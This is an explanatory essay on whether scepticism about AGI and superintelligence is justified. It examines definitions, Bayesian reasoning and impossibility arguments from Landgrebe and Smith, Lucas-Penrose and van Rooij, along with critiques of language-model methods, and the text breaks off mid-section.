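# Is Scepticism about AGI and Superintelligence Justified?

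## What is doubted, and what makes doubt justified

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Scepticism about them is doubt that machines will reach either level in the foreseeable future. Sceptics accept that chess programs and calculators have long outperformed people at single tasks. The dispute is over whether machines will match the breadth of human ability, and what would follow if they did. Most of it now concerns large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that developers then usually train further to carry out tasks. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists have all voiced doubts, often for unrelated reasons, so judging whether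 a sceptic is justified requires knowing exactly what that sceptic doubts.

### The definition sets the target

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To doubt AGI in this sense is to doubt that machines will do most of what people now get paid for, and do it better. The definition doesn't exclude manual work, so a sceptic could base this doubt largely on the state of robotics.

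*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The score excludes motor skills, and it also excludes earnings because a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. Clumsy robots are therefore no reason to doubt AGI of this kind, but a failure to learn and retain information would be a very good reason, even if the system were highly profitable.

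The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The institute polls a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's middle estimate of the year was 2050. Someone can consistently expect a machine to equal a well-educated adult by 2030 and doubt that any machine will meet this stricter standard by 2045. The forecasting website Metaculus has a question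 with a lower bar. A single system must manage a fixed list of tasks, and a credible statement from its developers that it could do so is enough.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, explicitly requires reliability, which the others leave implicit. His 2022 definition of AGI, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), calls for "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". A system that solves hard problems nine times in ten but blunders absurdly on the tenth might pass a test of ability and still be too unreliable to meet this definition.

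The term "superintelligence" is similarly ambiguous about how far a system must surpass humans. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels of AGI proposed by researchers at Google DeepMind. Systems of about 2024 had reached the first level, "Emerging AGI". The second requires a system to perform at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, and the last, "Superhuman", requires it to exceed all humans. Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, require a superintelligence to *greatly* exceed human performance in virtually all domains. A machine that was slightly better than every human in every field would therefore reach DeepMind's highest level but would not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

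In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was supported only under definitions based on task performance. It was not supported under definitions based on tested mental abilities or efficiency at learning new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without data on machines replacing workers. One person did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results illustrate that the verdict depends on the definition better than they measure how much it does.

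Forecasts also depend on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers then checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap probably reflects how the questions were framed rather than any difference between the two events. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. Better definitions would not end the disagreement, because people with similar training, in the same organisation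 and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Four claims and a suspended judgement

Even with the definition fixed, "I doubt it" can mean at least four things. The *impossibility claim* is that nobody can build AGI, in principle or in practice, by any method now conceivable. The *wrong-method claim* is that AGI is possible but present methods, chiefly large language models, will not produce it. The *not-soon claim* is that AGI is unlikely before a stated date; without the date, the claim has almost no content. The *no-superintelligence claim* is that AI will not go far beyond human ability, or will not do so quickly.

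These claims support one another less than they seem to. If AGI is impossible, it will not arrive by 2040 or any other date. But AGI could be far off and still possible, since a shortage of electricity or willing investors could delay it by thirty years. People often treat the impossibility claim and the wrong-method claim as one, yet they contradict each other, because the wrong-method claim grants that AGI is possible. A person may also expect human-level machines within ten years but think that progress will flatten out soon afterwards, for instance because laboratory experiments cannot be hurried.

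Doubting that present methods will produce AGI does not rule out AGI arriving soon, though the step from "wrong method" to "not soon" looks the most natural. To use invented figures, suppose someone has a 70% *credence* (degree of belief, from 0 to 100%) that present methods will fail. She gives AGI a 70% chance by 2040 if they succeed, and a 20% chance if they fail, since researchers may find something better in time. Her credence in AGI by 2040 should then be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35, or 35%. Even if she ruled out any replacement before 2040, it would still be 21%.

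Some people suspend judgement on all four claims, accepting neither the claims nor their denials. This differs from holding a credence of 50%. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and found it fair can confidently say that heads is 50% likely. If she is given a bent coin she has never seen, she may have only a wide range of estimates, or none she would stand by. Doubt about AGI can be either a low credence or the lack of a settled one, and speakers seldom make clear which they mean. Aguilera Briones describes a more radical, deflationary position, whose holders reject the yes-or-no question altogether.

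Doubt that AI is dangerous is separate from doubt that superintelligence is possible or near, although the literature tends to mix them. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects arguments against worrying about AI, including the claims that superintelligence is centuries away and that it is impossible. It sorts these arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which presupposes that the sceptics are wrong. Much of its reply is that people should prepare early because safety work may take longer than expected. That could be sound advice even if superintelligence were centuries away.

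### When a doubt is justified

A belief is epistemically justified when the believer's evidence supports it well enough, whether or not it turns out to be true. A traveller who reads the printed timetable and concludes that a train leaves at 9.10 has a justified belief, even if the operator cancelled the train a minute ago. Someone who picks 9.40 because it contains his lucky number does not, even if he turns out to be right. Similarly, the arrival of a machine that meets every definition of AGI in 2031 would not prove that the doubters of 2015 reasoned badly, nor would the absence of such a machine in 2060 prove that they reasoned well. Justification also depends on the evidence available at the time, so a doubt that fitted the evidence of 2015 may not fit the evidence of 2026.

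A low credence needs support as much as a high one. Someone who gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving by 2040 claims to know enough about the next fourteen years to put the odds at 49 to 1 against. She cannot justify that figure just by pointing out that nobody has shown AGI will arrive by then. She also needs evidence, such as a record of how rarely similar developments happen. Suspending judgement commits her to less, but it can also be unjustified, as when a patient with a clear diagnosis insists that nobody can know what is wrong.

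A person can have good reasons for a belief without holding it for those reasons. If a driver reads a garage's report that his brakes are badly worn, he has good reason to believe that they are, whether or not he does. Philosophers call this *propositional justification*. If he dismisses the report as a sales trick, but believes his brakes are worn because his horoscope warned him against travel, his belief lacks *doxastic justification*, which requires him to hold the belief because of the good reasons. Exposing his reliance on the horoscope reveals a fault in his thinking but doesn't weaken the garage's report. Doubters and believers about AGI may likewise have poor motives, but exposing those motives doesn't change the strength of the available evidence.

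### How far evidence should move a credence

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, relates a credence before some evidence to the credence after it. Its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

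Suppose a woman wonders whether the family next door has gone on holiday. It is August, and she puts the chance at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then she notices several days' post sticking out of the letterbox. She reckons she would see this 60% of the time if the family were away and 5% of the time if they were at home, so the likelihood ratio is 60/5 = 12. Her posterior odds are 1/4 × 12 = 3, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

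Her husband, who knows that the family hardly ever travels, started at 1%, or 1 to 99. He accepts the same likelihood ratio of 12 and ends at 12 to 99, about 11%. They still disagree about the holiday, despite agreeing about the evidence, because their priors differed. If the family always keeps its car in a garage, the empty driveway should move neither of them, because it would be empty either way and the likelihood ratio is 1. If the postman later mentions the overflowing letterbox, they should not multiply by 12 again, since they have already counted it.

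The same piece of evidence can have a different likelihood ratio for each of the four claims about AGI. Researchers would be much more likely to find proof that language models can never retain what they learn if the wrong-method claim were true than if it were false. But they would be about equally likely to find that proof whether or not engineers could build AGI by another method, so its ratio for the impossibility claim would be close to 1.

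### From Descartes to the present dispute

Doubts about whether machines can have general intelligence, as the term AGI requires, are older than the computer. In the *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, René Descartes argued that no machine could have enough different parts to cope with every situation in life as people can by using reason. He accepted that a machine might do some things better than any of us, but argued that we could tell it was a machine because it would fail at other things and couldn't reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it.

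In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections, nearly all of them versions of the claim that machine intelligence is impossible. One was theological. Others appealed to consciousness, to mathematical results on what formal systems cannot prove, and to things a machine would supposedly never do, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing also answered Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything, and what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, the hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be dreadful if they could.

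In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, extended the argument beyond human-level machines. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". That same year the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published an attack on AI research. The field failed to deliver on its early promises, British funders made deep cuts after a critical report in 1973, and another slump followed in the late 1980s. Most researchers turned to systems built for particular tasks.

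A small group kept the older aim and renamed it AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Large language models then brought it into general use. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. According to Aguilera Briones, critics and supporters largely agreed on what the model could do but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence. As of 2026, some people think AGI has already arrived, while others think it is decades away. OpenAI put the term at the centre of its charter in 2018, but its new principles give it less weight, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

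## The claim that general intelligence cannot be built

Most of the objections that Turing answered in 1950 were versions of the impossibility claim, and it still has serious defenders. Their task is hard because they must show that every conceivable method would fail. A list of failed systems cannot show this, so most of these defenders turn to mathematics.

"Impossible" can also mean more than one thing. A perpetual-motion machine would break the laws of physics. Counting every grain of sand in the Sahara by hand would break no law, but nobody will ever do it. Defenders of the impossibility claim do not always say which kind they mean, although what their arguments would prove depends heavily on it.

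### Complex systems and missing models

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI researcher, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue at length on mathematical grounds that general intelligence cannot be built in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument and answers objections to it. Landgrebe and Smith distinguish logic systems, which behave in ways that explicit equations can capture, from complex systems, which include every organism. A complex system in their sense evolves, stays out of equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states.

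Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, which scientists can model only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. They conclude that if nobody can obtain an adequate model of this system, no computer will reproduce what it does, and faster hardware would not help. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they object that the necessary mathematics does not exist. In their 2019 paper *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, they had already drawn the same conclusion from the difficulty of modelling human dialogue.

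The formal part of the case rests on *ergodicity*. A system is ergodic if its possible states do not fall into separate regions that it can never pass between. (Formally, every set of states that the system never enters or leaves has probability 0 or 1.) In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that, in an ergodic system, the average of a quantity along one very long run equals its average over all the possible states. For example, rolling one fair die a million times will give almost the same average, about 3.5, as rolling a million dice at once. In a non-ergodic system the two averages can differ, so a long record of one history may be a poor guide to any other.

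Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players would grow by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has multiplied her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. She typically loses about 5% a round, since the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949. If she starts with £100 and wins 50 rounds out of 100, she ends with about 52p. The mathematical average after 100 rounds is more than £13,000, because a few very lucky players win enough to outweigh the losses of the rest.

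The gamble illustrates non-ergodicity well, but it is also very easy to model. Two numbers and a coin describe it completely, and anyone can work out how a typical player will fare. Landgrebe and Smith fairly warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. But it does show that non-ergodicity alone does not make a process impossible to model mathematically, so they need the further claim that organisms are too complex to model.

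Their next step applies the idea to machine learning. A developer who trains a model minimises its average error on n examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk:

empirical risk = (1/n) × (error on example 1 + … + error on example n)

The developer cares about the true risk, which is the average error over all the cases the model will be used on. The average error on the training examples is a reliable guide to the true risk if those examples and the later cases come from the same *distribution*, meaning that each kind of case has the same probability in both. A program that learned to price houses in a stable market may go badly wrong in a crash, however well it did in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep producing cases unlike the earlier ones, so the two distributions will always differ and no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

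But the lack of a guarantee does not make failure certain. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it for ever. This process is non-ergodic because the share of heads settles at 90% or 10% in any single run but averages 50% across all possible runs. A program trained on one coin would at first predict the other badly, but it would soon correct itself if it kept counting heads and tails. Changing conditions are a serious problem for a system that stops learning when its training ends, which is a reason to doubt particular methods but not yet all of them.

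### Replies from neural networks and physics

Some believers in AGI answer Landgrebe and Smith with the *universal approximation* theorems. In 1989, George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer is large enough. They argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what she does, some network can approximate it as closely as desired.

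Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem proves only that such a network exists, not that training on a finite amount of data would ever find it. They are right, so the theorem does not show that AGI is achievable. A table listing a sensible answer to every possible question also exists in the mathematical sense, but nobody could ever write it out.

They also object, less convincingly, that the theorem covers only fixed functions over bounded inputs, whereas people live in an open and shifting world where no stable function may exist. What a person does next depends on their past, but that past can be part of the input, and a lifetime of sights and sounds is finite. Where behaviour is partly random, the function could give probabilities. It might be hopelessly hard to find, but that repeats the first objection.

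A deeper reply rests on a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, now called the *Church-Turing-Deutsch principle*. According to this principle, a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could in theory simulate it.

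Landgrebe and Smith first point out that the principle is a conjecture. They then argue that a simulation would need the right equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as that of the surroundings, with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has these or could measure them. This is a strong practical objection to copying a brain particle by particle. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AGI could be simulable in principle, so the impossibility they defend is that of obtaining the models in practice.

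Their last answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system, and so could not predict an open environment. That standard is too high, because the person whose brain is simulated can't predict an open environment either. If the simulation reacted to events as she would, it would be as intelligent as she is.

### Whether a machine must model the whole person

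The reasoning about data would seem to rule out human learning as well. A person's experience is also a finite sample of a changing world, and no theorem guarantees that it will serve her tomorrow, yet she usually copes. Landgrebe and Smith agree, and they define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation. So the lack of a guarantee cannot be what stops machines from doing the same. Landgrebe and Smith need the further premise that no engineer could ever give a machine whatever lets the brain, which they regard as wholly physical, cope without a guarantee.

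In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith's book does not establish this premise. Rapaport is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches. He notes that the book denies that any "known" type of mathematical model fits complex systems, so someone might still invent one that does. He concludes that Landgrebe and Smith have shown, at most, that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics. He also finds that they come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. If the term means that, it is no longer obvious that the brain is a complex system. A textbook on complex systems that they cite rejects the idea that such systems are beyond understanding and calls them algorithmic.

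The argument also depends on the claim that a machine with human abilities must reproduce the whole system behind them. As evidence, Landgrebe and Smith point out that partly disturbing the brain, as psychiatric illness or intoxication does, is enough to impair a person's behaviour. This supports the view that human thought depends on the rest of the brain, but it is poor evidence that all thought must. Alcohol makes people worse at mental arithmetic, but a pocket calculator can add without modelling any part of a brain.

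Rapaport distinguishes more carefully between simulating and emulating an ability. A system *simulates* another's ability if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by whatever means, and *emulates* it if it also goes through the same internal steps. He says that most AI researchers want simulation, whereas Landgrebe and Smith argue against the possibility of emulation. There is also no generic human brain to emulate. People vary widely in intelligence, and a machine only has to fall somewhere in the human range.

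General intelligence also does not have to be perfect. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith call for self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard human drivers have never met. Rapaport suggests that a useful test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Landgrebe and Smith also object that no model can predict how a conversation will go, but people converse without being able to predict this either.

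According to *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, an essay on the argument, modelling is difficult partly because small differences in a system's starting conditions can lead to big differences later. A forecaster's simulation will diverge from the real weather within a few weeks, but it will keep producing plausible weather. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon be thinking different thoughts from the original and still be thinking well. Landgrebe and Smith have good reasons to expect that nobody will forecast a particular person's behaviour in detail, but they have not shown that a machine would need to do so to be generally intelligent.

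Those who claim that general intelligence cannot be built admit that evidence from existing systems cannot prove their case. They criticise the benchmarks that developers use, but accept that a flawed test of an ability does not show that the ability is missing, let alone that no machine could have it.

### Gödel's theorem

An older argument relies on mathematical logic rather than the brain's complexity. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem that Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 to argue that the human mind is more than a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply to prove statements.

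For any such system S that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when S cannot prove it. If S proved G, it could also prove the denial of G. So if S is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, S cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

Suppose someone claims that a particular machine is equivalent to Lucas's mind. The statements that the machine can prove make up a system S. Lucas constructs the G for S and sees that it is true. The machine cannot prove it, so he can do something that the machine can't. He can repeat the argument for any other machine, and he concludes that no machine is equivalent to his mind.

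Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and S can prove that conditional statement too. To go further than the machine and see that G is true, Lucas has to know that S is consistent. He may know this for a short list of simple axioms, but he has no way of checking it for a system that captures everything a human mind can prove, which might be extremely long and complicated. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

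Moreover, nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that he thought were plainly true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction. If our reasoning contains contradictions, a machine could match it without being consistent, and Gödel's theorem would place no limit on what that machine could prove. If our reasoning is both mechanical and consistent, a second theorem of Gödel's implies that we could never use that reasoning to prove its own consistency, which fits the fact that nobody knows whether it is consistent.

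Lucas answered that human contradictions are slips, which people correct when they notice them. But a machine could also correct its slips. Penrose focused on statements that mathematicians regard as unassailable after careful checking. A mechanical procedure might still generate all of those statements, even if no mathematician could both identify the procedure and establish that it never errs.

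A blind spot of this kind is also probably not a sign of a lesser mind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but nobody considers him less intelligent for that. Turing had observed more generally in 1950 that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of the limits that apply to machines.

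### Whether anyone can learn human behaviour from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument what Lucas and Penrose deny, that human thought is a form of computation, so that an algorithm for it exists. They claim to prove that finding such an algorithm by learning from data is *intractable*.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, n. When n is 300, a method that takes n² steps needs 90,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs a 91-digit number of them. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning human behaviour is *NP-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large family for which nobody has found a tractable method, and most computer scientists believe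 none exists.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect data at no cost. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. A string of n binary digits describes the situation. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that for a random situation

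probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The vertical bars stand for the number of behaviours in a set, so |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of picking at random. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 25% of the time, and the program has to beat 25% by the margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as situations get longer, though no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, present or future, and needs only a small probability of finding such a program. These requirements are extremely weak, and if she could not meet them, real engineers with their messy data would seem to have no chance.

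The proof connects her task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples that each pair a string of digits, x, with a single digit, y. She knows that either some short, fast program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and she has to say which. Although the two cases are very different, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable.

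Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a tractable learning method. The solver could give it the examples from the puzzle, test the resulting program on fresh ones, repeat this many times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beat chance, the solver would know the first case held; otherwise, the second almost certainly would. This would be a tractable solution to the puzzle, but the puzzle has none, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have had such a method.

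Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades or so will be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They conclude the same about attempts to build major parts of the mind, such as language and reasoning. Building the parts separately would not solve the problem, they argue, because a tractable way to build and combine the parts would also be a tractable way to build the whole.

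Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr. Ingenia's examples come from human life in the informal problem, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no tractable method can learn from *every* such source, and computer scientists have long accepted something close to this. It does not follow that human behaviour is a source from which no tractable method can learn.

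Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour in the argument with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The argument would apply equally to a task as trivial as telling bright images from dark ones.

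Problems that are intractable in general often have easy cases. Drawing up a school timetable is NP-hard, but schools do it every year. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, lists ways round intractability results, including approximate solutions and regularities in the particular case. An approximate solution would not help Dr. Ingenia, because the theorem already covers any program that does slightly better than chance. Regularities might help her a great deal, because human behaviour is full of them. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the grammar of their language.

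How well a learning method suits such regularities depends on its *inductive bias*, which is its built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a bias that suited natural images. Guerzhoy says that a proof about AGI would have to take such biases into account. It would also need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

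A defender might try to repair the theorem by arguing that some human behaviour is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the result. Guerzhoy replies that people's working memory is small, so they generally need pen and paper to carry out such algorithms, and the result may be easier to learn to predict if the data include their written working. If someone encrypts a message with a secret key that is missing from the data, no machine will learn to predict the result. But no other person could predict it either, so this is hardly a failure to reach human-level intelligence.

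Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that the real task is at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, since she has advantages that real engineers lack. Guerzhoy grants that perfect data make her task easier. But letting the data come from any source could make it much harder, so the result does not show that the real task is at least as hard as hers.

His criticism is decisive against the theorem as it stands. It doesn't show that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he doesn't claim that it is. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. The claim of inevitability was one of their main targets, but the lack of a proof falls far short of showing that AGI is impossible.

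Dr. Ingenia's task also differs from building AGI when AGI is defined by ability. The task is to produce *human-like* behaviour, whereas AGI has to match or exceed people at intellectual tasks. The best chess programs beat every human player and make moves that no human would consider. A machine could likewise be superb at law, medicine and physics and still fail a test of human-like behaviour.

### Skill and the body

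Hubert Dreyfus, who published an attack on AI research in 1965, based his argument on everyday skill. When a child runs towards the road, an experienced driver sees at once what matters and responds without looking up a rule. Dreyfus held that this sense of what matters comes from having a body, needs and a life among other people, and that programmers could never write it all down as facts and rules.

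Dreyfus argued that common sense could not be fully captured in explicit facts and rules. The leading AI programs of his day consisted of such facts and rules, and their trouble with common sense largely supported his argument. It has much less force against neural networks, which acquire skills from examples without anyone stating the rules. By the early 1990s Dreyfus accepted that networks avoided some of his objections, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without human-like bodies and needs.

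Landgrebe and Smith make a related claim about practical intelligence, which they say operates below consciousness and supports the rest of our thinking. They believe nobody could ever provide the data to train a machine in it. But a robot can gather data by acting and recording what happens, as an infant does when she learns to grasp. No argument so far shows that such data couldn't be enough, though experiments may show that it isn't.

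### What success would mean for dates

If Landgrebe and Smith were right, anyone's credence in AGI on a computer by any date, however distant, should be close to zero. On Rapaport's more modest reading, the barrier would last until somebody found better mathematics. That could happen in ten years or never, so their argument couldn't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

A successful Lucas-Penrose argument would also hold for all time, but it would rule out much less. It would show that no ordinary computer can match human insight into certain mathematical truths. A computer without that insight might still outperform people at most economically valuable work, so AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it could arrive at any time. Penrose's explanation is that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. If so, engineers might one day build a device that uses them too.

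Van Rooij and colleagues mention a period, the next few decades or so, but it does not follow from their theorem. A result about NP-hardness concerns how quickly the computation a task requires grows as the task gets larger. It does not establish at what size the computation becomes infeasible, or whether a human-level machine would have to reach that size. A repaired theorem would be a good reason to expect learning from human examples to run into difficulty at some size, but someone would still have to work out which size. Dreyfus's argument would delay AGI until machines had suitable bodies and needs, so the date would depend on robotics.

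Someone who finds all these arguments unconvincing should still allow for the chance that she has missed something. Suppose, with invented figures, that she gives Landgrebe and Smith a 5% chance of being right that AGI is impossible, and gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2050 if they are wrong. Her overall probability of AGI by 2050 should then be 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%. For the possibility that they are right to bring this below 10% on its own, she would have to be more than 83% confident that they are.

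## The claim that present methods will not reach general intelligence

The failures of existing systems can be evidence for the wrong-method claim, but not for the impossibility claim. Some defenders of the wrong-method claim are trying to build a general intelligence themselves, but doubt that a large language model of any size will ever become one.

Their arguments depend on how such a model learns. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it learns to predict text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They normally freeze the weights when they release the model. After that, anything new it takes in has to fit into its *context window*, the text it can process at once.

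### What the critics think is missing

Gary Marcus, whose definition of AGI requires reliability, thinks neural networks cope badly with cases unlike those in their training data. In 1998 he described networks trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples, which end in 0. Given an odd number such as 1111, such a network would return 1110. A person would realise the rule was to copy, but the network had learned what to do with each digit separately, and the last digit had always been 0. In an October 2025 keynote covered by R&D World, Marcus said that today's models still often go wrong on unfamiliar material.

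Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that language models lack a *world model*, a learned model of how the physical world behaves. A system with a world model could predict the result of each possible action and choose the best, as a person imagines a sofa going through a doorway before lifting it. LeCun thinks text contains too little information to learn such a model from. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that her eyes send her brain about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. He wants networks to learn from video by predicting the gist of what happens next rather than every pixel.

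François Chollet, a former Google researcher, objects to the usual idea of intelligence. In 2019 he defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure averages the following over many tasks:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising to the task) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Someone who plays decent chess after 20 hours therefore scores higher than someone who needs 2,000 hours to play as well. Having many skills is poor evidence of intelligence if acquiring them took a vast amount of data. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmark to test learning efficiency with unfamiliar puzzles, though AI systems' scores on it have since risen steeply.

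One online sceptic combined arguments of this kind in late 2025 and put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. The estimate is based mainly on how slowly AI systems learn.

### Slow learning

The sceptic's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019. It first learned by imitating records of human games. By the sceptic's figures, it then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against versions of itself. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, so the program needed more than 2,500 times as much.

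Inefficient learning matters less if data are plentiful. A medical school has to train every doctor separately, whereas a developer can train a model once and copy it, so even very inefficient training may be worthwhile. The comparison also leaves out the head start that evolution gives a human player. Pretraining gives language models a head start too, and they can often learn a simple new task from a few examples in the context window.

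But some skills leave few records. Therapists rarely publish their sessions, and executives don't release transcripts of their negotiations. Other skills go out of date as circumstances change. Some leading StarCraft players suspected that AlphaStar stopped rising in the rankings because its opponents played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while its weights stayed fixed.

Developers have partly overcome the shortage with *reinforcement learning* on checkable tasks. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model generates its own data, so it need not imitate anyone. By late 2026 this was a standard part of training for mathematics and programming, where checks are quick and easy to run. The method is much harder to apply to therapy, where a good result may take months to appear and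 experts may disagree about it. It also compensates for slow learning but does not fix it, because the model may still need thousands of attempts where a person needs five.

### Learning after deployment

A model with frozen weights does not improve with experience as a new employee does, who may be little use in her first week and indispensable after a year. Apart from any notes in its context window, the model starts every job as it started the last one. This is largely why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

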